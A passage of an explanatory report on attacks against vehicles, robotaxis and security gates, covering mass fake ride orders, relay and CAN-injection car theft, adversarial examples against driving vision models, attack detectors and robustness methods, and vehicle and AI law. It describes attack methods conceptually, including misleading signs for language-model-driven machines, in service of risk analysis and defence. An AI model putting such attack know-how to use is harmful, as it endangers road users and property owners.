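The car correctly detected a person beside it and followed a sensible rule, which the attacker exploited, so better perception would not have helped Fulop. Waymo could let remote staff override the rule, but then anyone who stole an employee's login could make a car drive at a pedestrian.

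### Sending taxis to the wrong place

On 1 September 2022, false orders sent drivers for Yandex Taxi, Russia's largest ride-hailing service, to the same part of western Moscow and caused a traffic jam. *Gridlock as hackers order hundreds of taxis to same place in Moscow* (Holroyd, 2022) reported that the hacktivist group Anonymous claimed responsibility. Yandex put the number at "several dozen drivers", according to Engadget's *Anonymous claims responsibility for Moscow traffic jam tied to app exploit*. Accounts of how long the jam lasted range from 40 minutes to more than two hours. Yandex said it had improved the algorithm that detects such attacks, but did not say how the attackers had placed the orders.

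In a similar case in July 2025, Riley Walz, a software engineer known for pranks, got 50 people to order a Waymo driverless taxi at the same time on a dead-end street in San Francisco. SFist's *50 Waymos Sent to Dead End SF Street in Prankster's DDOS Attack* (2025) reported that none of them took the ride and that Waymo charged each of them a $5 no-show fee. The fees totaled about $250. Waymo stopped offering rides until the next morning, according to Hong's *A San Francisco ‘tech prankster’ got 50 Waymos ordered* (2026). Bedigan (2025) wrote in The Independent that the pause affected only the immediate area.

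Walz called it a DDoS, short for *distributed denial of service*, in which many computers overwhelm a service with requests. The participants used the app as customers do and didn't break into anything, although Hong's article treats the prank as a sign of weak cybersecurity in robotaxis. The Moscow drivers were human and also got stuck, so the weakness is in how a ride-hailing company accepts orders, whether or not a person drives the car. A company can limit how many cars it sends to one street, but it would then have to turn away real customers after a concert.

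### Stealing cars electronically

Car theft is the established criminal use of vehicle hacking. A keyless car treats a correct coded reply from its key as proof that the key is near, and unlocks. In a *relay attack*, thieves use radio equipment to pass signals between the car and a key that is farther away, such as one inside the owner's house. Encrypting the reply doesn't help, because the relayed reply is genuine.

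The best figures come from the Crime Survey for England and Wales, which asks people about crimes they have experienced. According to the UK's statistics office, ONS, it asks whether thieves got into a vehicle by manipulating the signal from a remote locking device. The charity Crimestoppers, citing the survey, says this happened in 40% of vehicle thefts in 2022/23. It also gives a Metropolitan Police estimate that thieves use signal jammers in about 60% of vehicle thefts in London. *Alarming Rise In Vehicle Thefts Using Signal Manipulation* reports that thieves manipulated the signal in 58% of thefts from April 2023 to March 2024. They used a physical key or electronic fob in another 18%, down from 33% in 2018–2019, and forced a lock in 13%.

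These percentages are inexact. Auto Express points out that the survey depends on victims' reports, and that people can't always be certain how someone got into their car. An owner who finds the car gone and no broken glass may assume that thieves copied the signal. The category also includes jamming, which stops a car from locking, and replaying a recorded signal, so not every case was a relay attack.

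But the police and researchers working for insurers broadly agree with the survey. A spokesperson for the National Police Chiefs' Council said the police believe such devices were involved in most UK vehicle thefts in recent years, according to NVCRP's *New legislation strengthens action against keyless vehicle theft*. Thatcham Research, which tests vehicle security for insurers, attributes most UK vehicle thefts to organised gangs, according to Insurance Edge's *Thatcham Research welcomes new offences on car theft tech devices* (2026).

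The ONS also reported the survey's estimate of 596,000 vehicle-related thefts in the year to December 2025, 14% fewer than a year earlier. That total includes thefts of belongings and parts from vehicles, so taking 58% of it would not give the number of relay thefts.

Some thieves inject messages into the CAN bus instead. They connect a device to the car's wiring, and it sends forged messages that the car's computers accept as coming from the unit that checks the key. This exploits the same weakness as the Jeep attack, but the thief does it beside the car rather than remotely. The figures for manipulated locking signals don't measure how common this is, since the attack doesn't involve the key's signal.

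Both methods are software or radio attacks on conventional cars, and neither has to fool a trained model. Auto Express' *Keyless car theft devices outlawed at last* reported that a 2026 law makes it a crime to make, import, supply or possess the equipment, which suggests that thieves could get it from others. One skilled person can therefore equip many thieves who don't understand how the attacks work. Criminals don't seem to have taken over steering and brakes remotely so far, as researchers have, perhaps because thieves want an undamaged car they can sell.

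### Do attackers bother with adversarial examples?

An attacker can compute a *gradient* to work out how to change each pixel to increase a model's error. Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) argued in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* that attackers facing machine learning systems mostly use simple tactics instead. The idea came from a 2022 research seminar where people from industry kept telling the academics that "real attackers guess".

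Their reasoning is economic. An attacker can compare methods by calculating

*p* × *V* − *C*,

where *V* is what success is worth, *p* is the chance of success, and *C* is the cost, including working time and the risk of getting caught. This is a simplification, but it shows why relay attacks are popular. They work often, the equipment is reusable, and the thief gets a car. Hiding a stop sign with a transferred sticker failed in most tests on commercial cars, and a thief would gain nothing from it even if it worked.

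In a conference talk in 2023, Apruzzese and colleagues described a contest that shows how researchers can misjudge *C*. Entrants had to get fraudulent web pages past a detector with as few queries as possible. The winning team needed 320 queries and the third-placed team 608, but the winners submitted last and the third-placed team first. Both teams relied only on their own expertise. A count of queries doesn't include the time the winners spent thinking. Of 88 papers on attacking or defending machine learning at four leading security conferences from 2019 to 2021, only three gave any cost in money, and none counted human work.

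The talk also showed that some fraudsters could still confuse a commercial phishing detector with decades-old tricks. This evidence comes from internet fraud and spam, where attackers can try thousands of times and failure has almost no consequences, so it may not apply to someone who wants to sabotage a single car. Apruzzese and colleagues also admitted that they could not yet prove their claim. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) repeats that there is no concrete evidence of real attackers using gradients to get past software that detects network intrusions. It cites the earlier work for this and doesn't report a new search, so it shouldn't count as independent confirmation.

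### What the incident records contain

Apruzzese and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about harm or near-harm involving AI, and found no incident caused by an adversarial example. The database has since grown, reaching 1,366 incidents by March 2026, according to a count cited by Krawczyk, Szczepkowski and colleagues (2026) in *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems*. They found that contributors are inconsistent in filling in the optional classifications, which include the attacker's intent, so anyone repeating the search would have to read the descriptions rather than rely on those labels.

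The US research organisation MITRE runs ATLAS, a catalogue of techniques and case studies of attacks on AI systems. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, by Raff, Benaroch and Farris, examines eight cases, most of them from ATLAS and the rest from well-known papers. It considers whether each happened outside academic work and with malicious intent. Most were experiments or flaws that outsiders had reported to the company concerned. None involved a vehicle or a weapon.

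The clearest crime on Raff and colleagues' list was a fraud against a government tax system in China that used face recognition to approve invoices. The criminals combined stolen photographs with deepfakes that imitated a live person's responses, and obtained $77 million. This supports the economic argument, because the system was valuable to attack and the criminals deceived it with no reported use of gradients. However, Raff and colleagues left out cases in which the attackers used no machine learning, so they would also have excluded a strip of tape on a speed limit sign.

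Krawczyk and colleagues cite another study that counted 89 "real-world" attack scenarios in ATLAS and the AI Incident Database, but researchers often use that phrase for tests on real products. For example, the OECD's record about photographs opening Chinese door locks describes a test by consumer associations. Such a record is evidence that an attack is possible, but not that a criminal has tried it.

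For vehicles, *Testing autonomous vehicles and AI* (2024) found no case in the media or earlier research of anyone poisoning a model's training data. It lists a few road incidents in which a vision system failed, and notes that people generally assume these were accidents.

### Would anyone notice?

That assumption is the main weakness in the argument from missing records. If a car brakes for no reason or misses a sign, its owner will probably blame the software. *Testing autonomous vehicles and AI* describes forensic investigation of deception attacks as still challenging. Investigators may need the manufacturer's help to read a car's data, and the police often stop once they have recorded the scene and any traffic offences. A sticker might still be on the sign when they arrive, but a laser or projected image would leave nothing behind.

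Organisations also lack guidance on how to describe an attack on an AI system, according to *Practice-Informed, Practice-Ready* (2024). Without common terms, one company may record an attack that fools a camera as a security incident, while another records it as poor performance. The paper proposed a reporting scheme that has since become the basis for a European standard.

A simple calculation shows how much the silence can tell us. If *n* attacks have taken place and each has a probability *r* of being recognised and published, the chance that none appears in the records is

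(1 − *r*)ⁿ.

If only one attack in ten comes to light, the chance that none is recorded is about 35% for ten attacks and about 0.5% for fifty. The lack of recorded attacks is therefore fairly good evidence against a widespread criminal practice, but poor evidence against a few isolated attempts. If only one attack in a hundred came to light, all fifty would probably go unrecorded.

The motive also affects *r*. Protesters and pranksters publish their own videos, and owners soon notice a stolen car is gone. Someone trying to make a crash look like an accident would have good reason to keep quiet. That person would also have to choose a method that often fails over simpler forms of sabotage.

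### How AI may change attackers' costs

According to Hong, Louay Abdelkader of QNX, which makes software for cars, told Fortune that AI has greatly reduced the time attackers need to find and exploit flaws. His company benefits when carmakers spend more on security, and the article gives no measurements. But at least one documented case is consistent with his claim. In July 2026, an AI model found the server flaw that let Shubham Shah unlock a test car.

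The AI did only part of the work. Shah already knew the company's systems from an earlier break-in, chose the target and tested the result on a car. But searching a server for forgotten addresses is slow and repetitive, and a criminal could use a model for it as easily as a researcher can.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tests how well AI models can attack simulated computer networks. Success in these tests is relevant to attacks on a carmaker's servers, but it doesn't show that a model can attack a vehicle. To control the brakes, an intruder must also reach the car's internal network, which took weeks of work on the Jeep. An AI model might shorten that work, but somebody would probably still need the car or its parts to check the results.

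AI reduces the part of *C* in the earlier formula that comes from reading, programming and searching. It helps much less with buying a car to practise on, aiming a laser at traffic or putting up a sign without being seen. Most of the work in a software compromise happens at a computer, so AI will probably reduce *C* for that route before it does much to reduce it for printed patterns and lasers.

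Raff and colleagues expect that if a company improves its ordinary security but leaves its models as they are, deceiving the models will eventually become the easiest attack. They think governments and banks should worry first, because governments face hostile states with large resources and an attack on a bank can pay very well. At present, attackers do much worse without full access to a model. Raff and colleagues cite an experiment in which attacks made with imperfect knowledge succeeded at most 33% of the time, compared with 100% for attacks with full access, known as white-box attacks.

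Vehicles and robots that use language models could change the order sooner. A sign that misleads such a machine consists of ordinary words, so an attacker can guess the wording or ask a chatbot for suggestions, without computing a gradient.

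## Which safeguards work, and what does the law require?

Ordinary computer security would have stopped many of the break-ins to cars and gates. Deception, such as altering a sign, is harder to prevent because a defence that works against known attacks may fail against a new one. The law also covers break-ins in more detail than altered signs.

### Keeping an intruder away from the brakes

The Jeep attack needed several weaknesses in a row, from Sprint's open network to the chip that accepted unsigned software. Fixing any one of them would have blocked that route, which is why engineers build security in layers. Layers help less if one stolen password gets an intruder past several of them.

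One layer of protection is to put a car's radio and brakes on separate networks. A gateway between them can let the radio read the car's speed but block any brake commands the radio sends. In a driverless car, though, the gateway has to let the main computer brake and steer.

Carmakers can also attach proof of origin to each message. The sender calculates a short code

*a* = *H*(*k*, *n*, *d*),

where *d* is the data, *n* is a counter that goes up with every message, and *k* is a secret key that only the sender and receiver hold. The receiver repeats the calculation and ignores the message if the result differs. The counter stops an intruder from recording a genuine command and sending it again.

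Without the key, the intruder has to guess the code, *a*. If the code takes up three of the eight bytes in a classic CAN message, each guess has one chance in 2²⁴, or about 17 million, of being right. At 1,000 messages a second, the intruder would need more than four hours on average to guess correctly, and the receiver could raise an alarm long before then. But the code leaves less room for data, and it doesn't help if the intruder controls a computer that holds the key.

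Digital signatures protect updates in a similar way, but a signature only proves that the maker once approved the software. An intruder may try to reinstall an old, correctly signed version with a known flaw, so the car also has to refuse outdated versions.

Security gates need the same measures. The relay in Megvii's product let any computer on the network open the door. If it had required a code like *a*, most of those computers could not have done so.

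When these layers fail, a company can fix its server for all customers with one update, sometimes within hours, but a fix to the cars' own software can take months or years to reach every car.

### Can several sensors outvote a false one?

A car with several kinds of sensor can compare their readings, but the benefit depends on what it does when they disagree. Suppose an attacker can fool the camera with probability *p* and the lidar with probability *q*, independently, and the car brakes whenever either one reports an obstacle. The attacker then has to fool both to hide a real obstacle, but only one of them to create a false one. The chances of success are

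- hiding a real obstacle: *p* × *q*
- creating a false obstacle: 1 − (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*)

If *p* and *q* are both 10%, these chances are 1% and 19%. If the car brakes only when both sensors report an obstacle, they swap. If radar is added as a third, equally reliable sensor and the car brakes when at least two sensors report an obstacle, both chances are 2.8%.

Real driving software rarely takes a simple vote among its sensors. An attacker may also be able to fool two sensors at once, as one specially shaped object did with camera and lidar. There is little evidence on such attacks because researchers have rarely tried them against several sensors combined, Zhang and colleagues found.

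A working lidar doesn't necessarily protect a car whose cameras are under attack. *AD²* (Sahu, Hazra and colleagues, 2026) tested three attacks that disrupted only the camera images of two driving programs, Transfuser and Interfuser, in the CARLA simulator. One blurred the images, as sound waves can do by disturbing a camera's stabiliser. Another added coloured stripes, as electromagnetic interference can. The third made small changes designed to make a detector register objects that weren't there.

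The driving score was the percentage of the route completed, multiplied by a penalty for each violation, such as 0.5 for hitting a pedestrian or 0.7 for running a red light. Blurring every frame cut Transfuser's score from 100 to 0.13 and Interfuser's from 74 to 1.5. Blurring about two frames a second cut Transfuser's score to 36 and Interfuser's to 70.

Other results were erratic. Severe stripes in every frame reduced Transfuser's score to 0.26, but the same stripes in every fourth frame left it at 100. Interfuser sometimes scored higher under attack than without one. All the driving tests used the same 1,130-metre simulated route, so the scores show that such failures can happen but not how often they would.

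### Detecting an attack

Sahu and colleagues also trained a detector, called AD² like the paper, to recognise the three attacks. It checks whether the overlapping views from three cameras agree with each other and with the previous set of images. It classified all 4,450 test samples correctly and took 0.16 milliseconds for each, so it would add little delay to a car's driving system. An earlier detector got 98.1% right and had about 20 times as many parameters.

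The conditions favoured the detector because it had been trained on the same three attacks in the same simulator, and the attackers didn't know about it. A more general method, which looks for unusual images without being trained on particular attacks, detected the blur but also flagged more than 99% of normal images as attacks. Recognising unfamiliar attacks is therefore still difficult.

The perfect score also can't show that the detector is reliable enough to trigger the brakes. It raised no false alarms on 1,780 normal samples, but its actual false alarm rate could still be as high as about 0.17%. At 20 checks a second, or 72,000 an hour, that rate would mean about 120 false alarms an hour. The car could wait for several alarms in a row before braking, but it would then react more slowly to a real attack.

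AD² would probably miss a sticker on a road sign. The sticker is physically there, so all the cameras see it and it stays in place from one image to the next. An attacker who knows about a consistency check can also design an attack that passes it, as the FlyTrap researchers did with their umbrella.

### Training a model to resist

*Adversarial training* changes the model itself. At each step, the developer computes an attack on the current model and then trains the model to give the right answer anyway. This amounts to searching for the parameters *θ* that minimise

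E[max *L*(*f_θ*(*x* + *δ*), *y*)],

where *L* measures the model's error and the maximum is over every change *δ* within the limit *ε*. The method is expensive. If each attack takes ten rounds of calculation, training takes roughly eleven times as much computing as usual.

Training a model on altered images also leaves many errors. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, tested models on a standard collection of small pictures showing ten kinds of object. Ordinary models can label nearly all of them correctly without an attack. The best model in the study got about 74% right under attack, even though the attacker could change each pixel by only about 3% of the brightness range. A black and white sticker changes some pixels far more than that, so a model trained on such small changes may not resist it.

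*Certified robustness* means a mathematical proof that no change within a stated limit can alter the model's answer. *PatchCleanser* (Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2022) offers such a proof for patches. It moves a mask across the picture so that at least one position hides the whole patch. If the model gives the right answer with every possible pair of masks, no single patch up to the stated size can change the result.

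On a large collection of everyday pictures, PatchCleanser labelled 83.9% correctly when there was no attack. For 62.1% of the pictures, it could prove that no single square patch covering 2% of the picture would change its answer. The method runs the model on dozens of masked copies of each picture, which is a lot of computation for a car with several cameras. On a stop sign, a mask big enough to cover the stickers might also cover the word the car needs to read.

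### What should a machine do when in doubt?

A warning is useful only if the machine can respond safely. Sahu and colleagues suggest switching to a backup controller that parks the car, but they leave this for future work.

A car that stops whenever it is unsure can be easy to stop on purpose, as the protesters with traffic cones found. Caution can also delay a car when nobody is attacking it. Interfuser's safety controller probably helped it cope with the attacks better than Transfuser did, but without any attack Interfuser completed only 74% of the route before running out of time, because it drove slowly and stopped unnecessarily. A car could instead slow down first, rely more on the sensors that still agree, and leave the traffic lane before stopping. That makes a false alarm less disruptive, although the car still needs some trustworthy sensors to pull over.

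A security gate's designers have to choose whether it opens or stays shut when its power or software fails. If it opens, an intruder can get in by making it fail. If it stays shut, employees can't get in, and people inside may be unable to escape a fire. Many buildings avoid part of this conflict with a door that stays locked from the outside but always opens from the inside with a handle. An airport can keep a failed passport gate shut and send travellers to an officer, though they then have to wait.

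### What a human supervisor can add

People can notice things a model wasn't trained to detect, such as a Marine hiding under a cardboard box. But a human supervisor can prevent harm only with enough time, trustworthy information and a way to intervene.

Some attacks, such as the road patch that looked like dirt, take effect before a driver has time to react. Waymo's remote staff can respond to queries from its cars but can't watch every car continuously, because only about one agent is on duty for every 43 vehicles.

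A supervisor who sees only the data the attacker has altered may make the same mistake as the software. A guard watching the doctored video at Waterloo would also have seen Tom Cruise. A separate camera or a direct look at the person would have helped more than a guard watching the same video.

Supervision also fails when people get too many false alarms, as may have happened to the guards in Baltimore's schools, or when a correction doesn't reach the people acting on the alert. Adding a person helps most where alerts are infrequent and the machine can wait for an answer, as at a passport gate.

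### What UN Regulation 155 requires of carmakers

*UN Regulation No. 155* (2025), from the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), is the main international rule on vehicle cybersecurity. Some countries outside Europe, including Japan, also apply UNECE's vehicle rules. The European Union has required all new cars to comply with the regulation since July 2024.

A carmaker needs a certificate for how it manages security, valid for up to three years, and a separate approval for each type of vehicle. To get both, it must assess the risks to the vehicle, protect against them and test the protections. It must also monitor vehicles after sale, report to the authority at least once a year, and make sure investigators can get data about attempted attacks. According to *Cyber Security and Software Updating*, a page from the Vehicle Certification Agency, the British approval authority, only vehicle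 makers can obtain this approval, so they have to identify the risks their suppliers introduce and pass security requirements on to them.

An annex lists threats that every maker must consider. It covers most software attacks known from research, including hacked servers, dishonest employees, forged CAN messages, corrupted updates and stolen signing keys. Under its remedies, a vehicle "shall verify the authenticity and integrity of messages it receives" from outside, but measures to detect malicious messages on the CAN bus only "should be considered". Makers must deal with serious flaws "within a reasonable timeframe".

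The annex has no entry for altered road signs or other adversarial objects. Its closest entries cover interference with sensors and tampering with the data they collect, such as by holding a magnet near a gearbox sensor. The remedies it lists for these are controls on remote access and protection against unauthorised access, which would not stop someone from putting a sticker on a road sign. The annex also mentions false satellite signals, and suggests in another entry that comparing data from different sources could help against manipulated sensor data.

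Makers must also consider "any other relevant risk", which could include doctored signs. However, the approval authority tests only a sample of the measures the maker documented, to check that they have been implemented, and the sample focuses on risks the assessment rated as high. If a maker rates doctored signs as a low risk and the authority accepts this, nobody has to test the car with one.

ISO/SAE 21434, an international standard from 2021, describes how to manage cybersecurity risks throughout a vehicle's life. Carmakers commonly use it to prepare for approval, but the regulation doesn't require it. UNECE mentions it only in a footnote, as an example of what an approval authority's staff should know about.

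### What the United States requires

The United States doesn't apply Regulation 155. Carmakers there certify that their own vehicles meet federal safety standards, and no authority has to approve a design before sale. The road-safety regulator, NHTSA, can seek a recall afterwards, as it did with the Jeep. Its cybersecurity guidance for carmakers is voluntary.

The federal government does not separately approve the cybersecurity of driverless cars either. In 2021 NHTSA began requiring companies to report certain crashes involving automated driving, which could reveal an attack if someone recognised it. States hold much of the authority to let driverless cars operate. California rules that took effect in 2018 required companies to certify, before offering driverless cars to the public, that the cars could detect and respond to cyberattacks.

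Another federal rule, issued by the Commerce Department in January 2025, bans certain Chinese and Russian products from connected passenger vehicles. The ban covers software for automated driving and external communications from model year 2027, and hardware for external communications from model year 2030. The rule also bars manufacturers with sufficient ties to China or Russia from selling connected cars in the United States, even if they build them there.

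The rule could prevent a hostile government from using a supplier's access to reach a fleet, the concern raised by Ruter's tests of a Chinese bus in Oslo. But it doesn't cover vehicles over 10,000 pounds, which include most buses and heavy lorries, and it doesn't show that the software it permits is secure.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU AI Act is unusual in mentioning adversarial examples by name. The European Commission's *Article 15* requires AI systems that the Act classifies as high-risk to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Their protections must include, "where appropriate", measures against adversarial examples and poisoned training data. Under the article, backup or fail-safe plans may help to make a system robust.

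Article 15 sets no maximum error rate under attack and prescribes no test. Makers must declare their system's accuracy in the instructions, but the article doesn't explicitly require them to include accuracy under deliberate attack. The Commission is to encourage better benchmarks and ways of measuring robustness. Nolte et al., in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, also found shortcomings in these provisions and hope their analysis will help those writing the technical standards. None of the vehicle or AI rules described here specifies a test with doctored signs or other adversarial objects.

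These duties don't apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for listed sensitive uses, such as certain kinds of biometric identification, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Systems already in use by those dates are generally exempt unless their design changes significantly. Those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design doesn't change.

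Cars fall largely outside Article 15 even after 2028. The Act puts vehicles that need type approval in a group of products with their own safety laws. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a copy of the amending law, only a few of the Act's provisions apply directly to this group, and Article 15 isn't one of them. The Commission has to take the Act's requirements into account when it writes certain new vehicle rules, so those rules could still require carmakers to protect against adversarial examples.

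The same law moved machinery, which can include robots, into this group. It specifically required the Commission to update the machinery rules with safety requirements that reflect those of the AI Act. These requirements must apply by 2 August 2028.

The Act treats face-recognition systems differently depending on their purpose. The extract in Statewatch's *Annex I* lists *remote biometric identification* as high-risk, which would cover a station camera that searches a crowd for people on a watchlist. The extract excludes systems used only to confirm that someone is who they claim to be. A passage of the Act reproduced by the Future of Life Institute also excludes confirming a person's identity for "security access to premises". A passport gate that compares a traveller with their passport photo therefore doesn't count as remote identification.

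The Act is less clear about gates that search a whole list of employees, because they identify a person instead of checking a claimed identity. It defines remote identification as identification that works without people's active involvement, typically at a distance. The high-risk rules may therefore cover cameras that identify people as they walk down a corridor, but not a terminal that employees must stop and look into.

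Even a gate outside the high-risk list has to meet some security requirements. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act covers most connected products, including biometric readers, and most of its duties apply from 11 December 2027. These duties include secure default settings and security updates, which address the missing passwords and slow repairs found in several door terminals. A high-risk AI system that meets certain conditions under the Cyber Resilience Act will also count as meeting Article 15's cybersecurity requirements.

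The AI Act doesn't cover systems used exclusively for military purposes, which leaves AI weapons to other rules, such as the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09.
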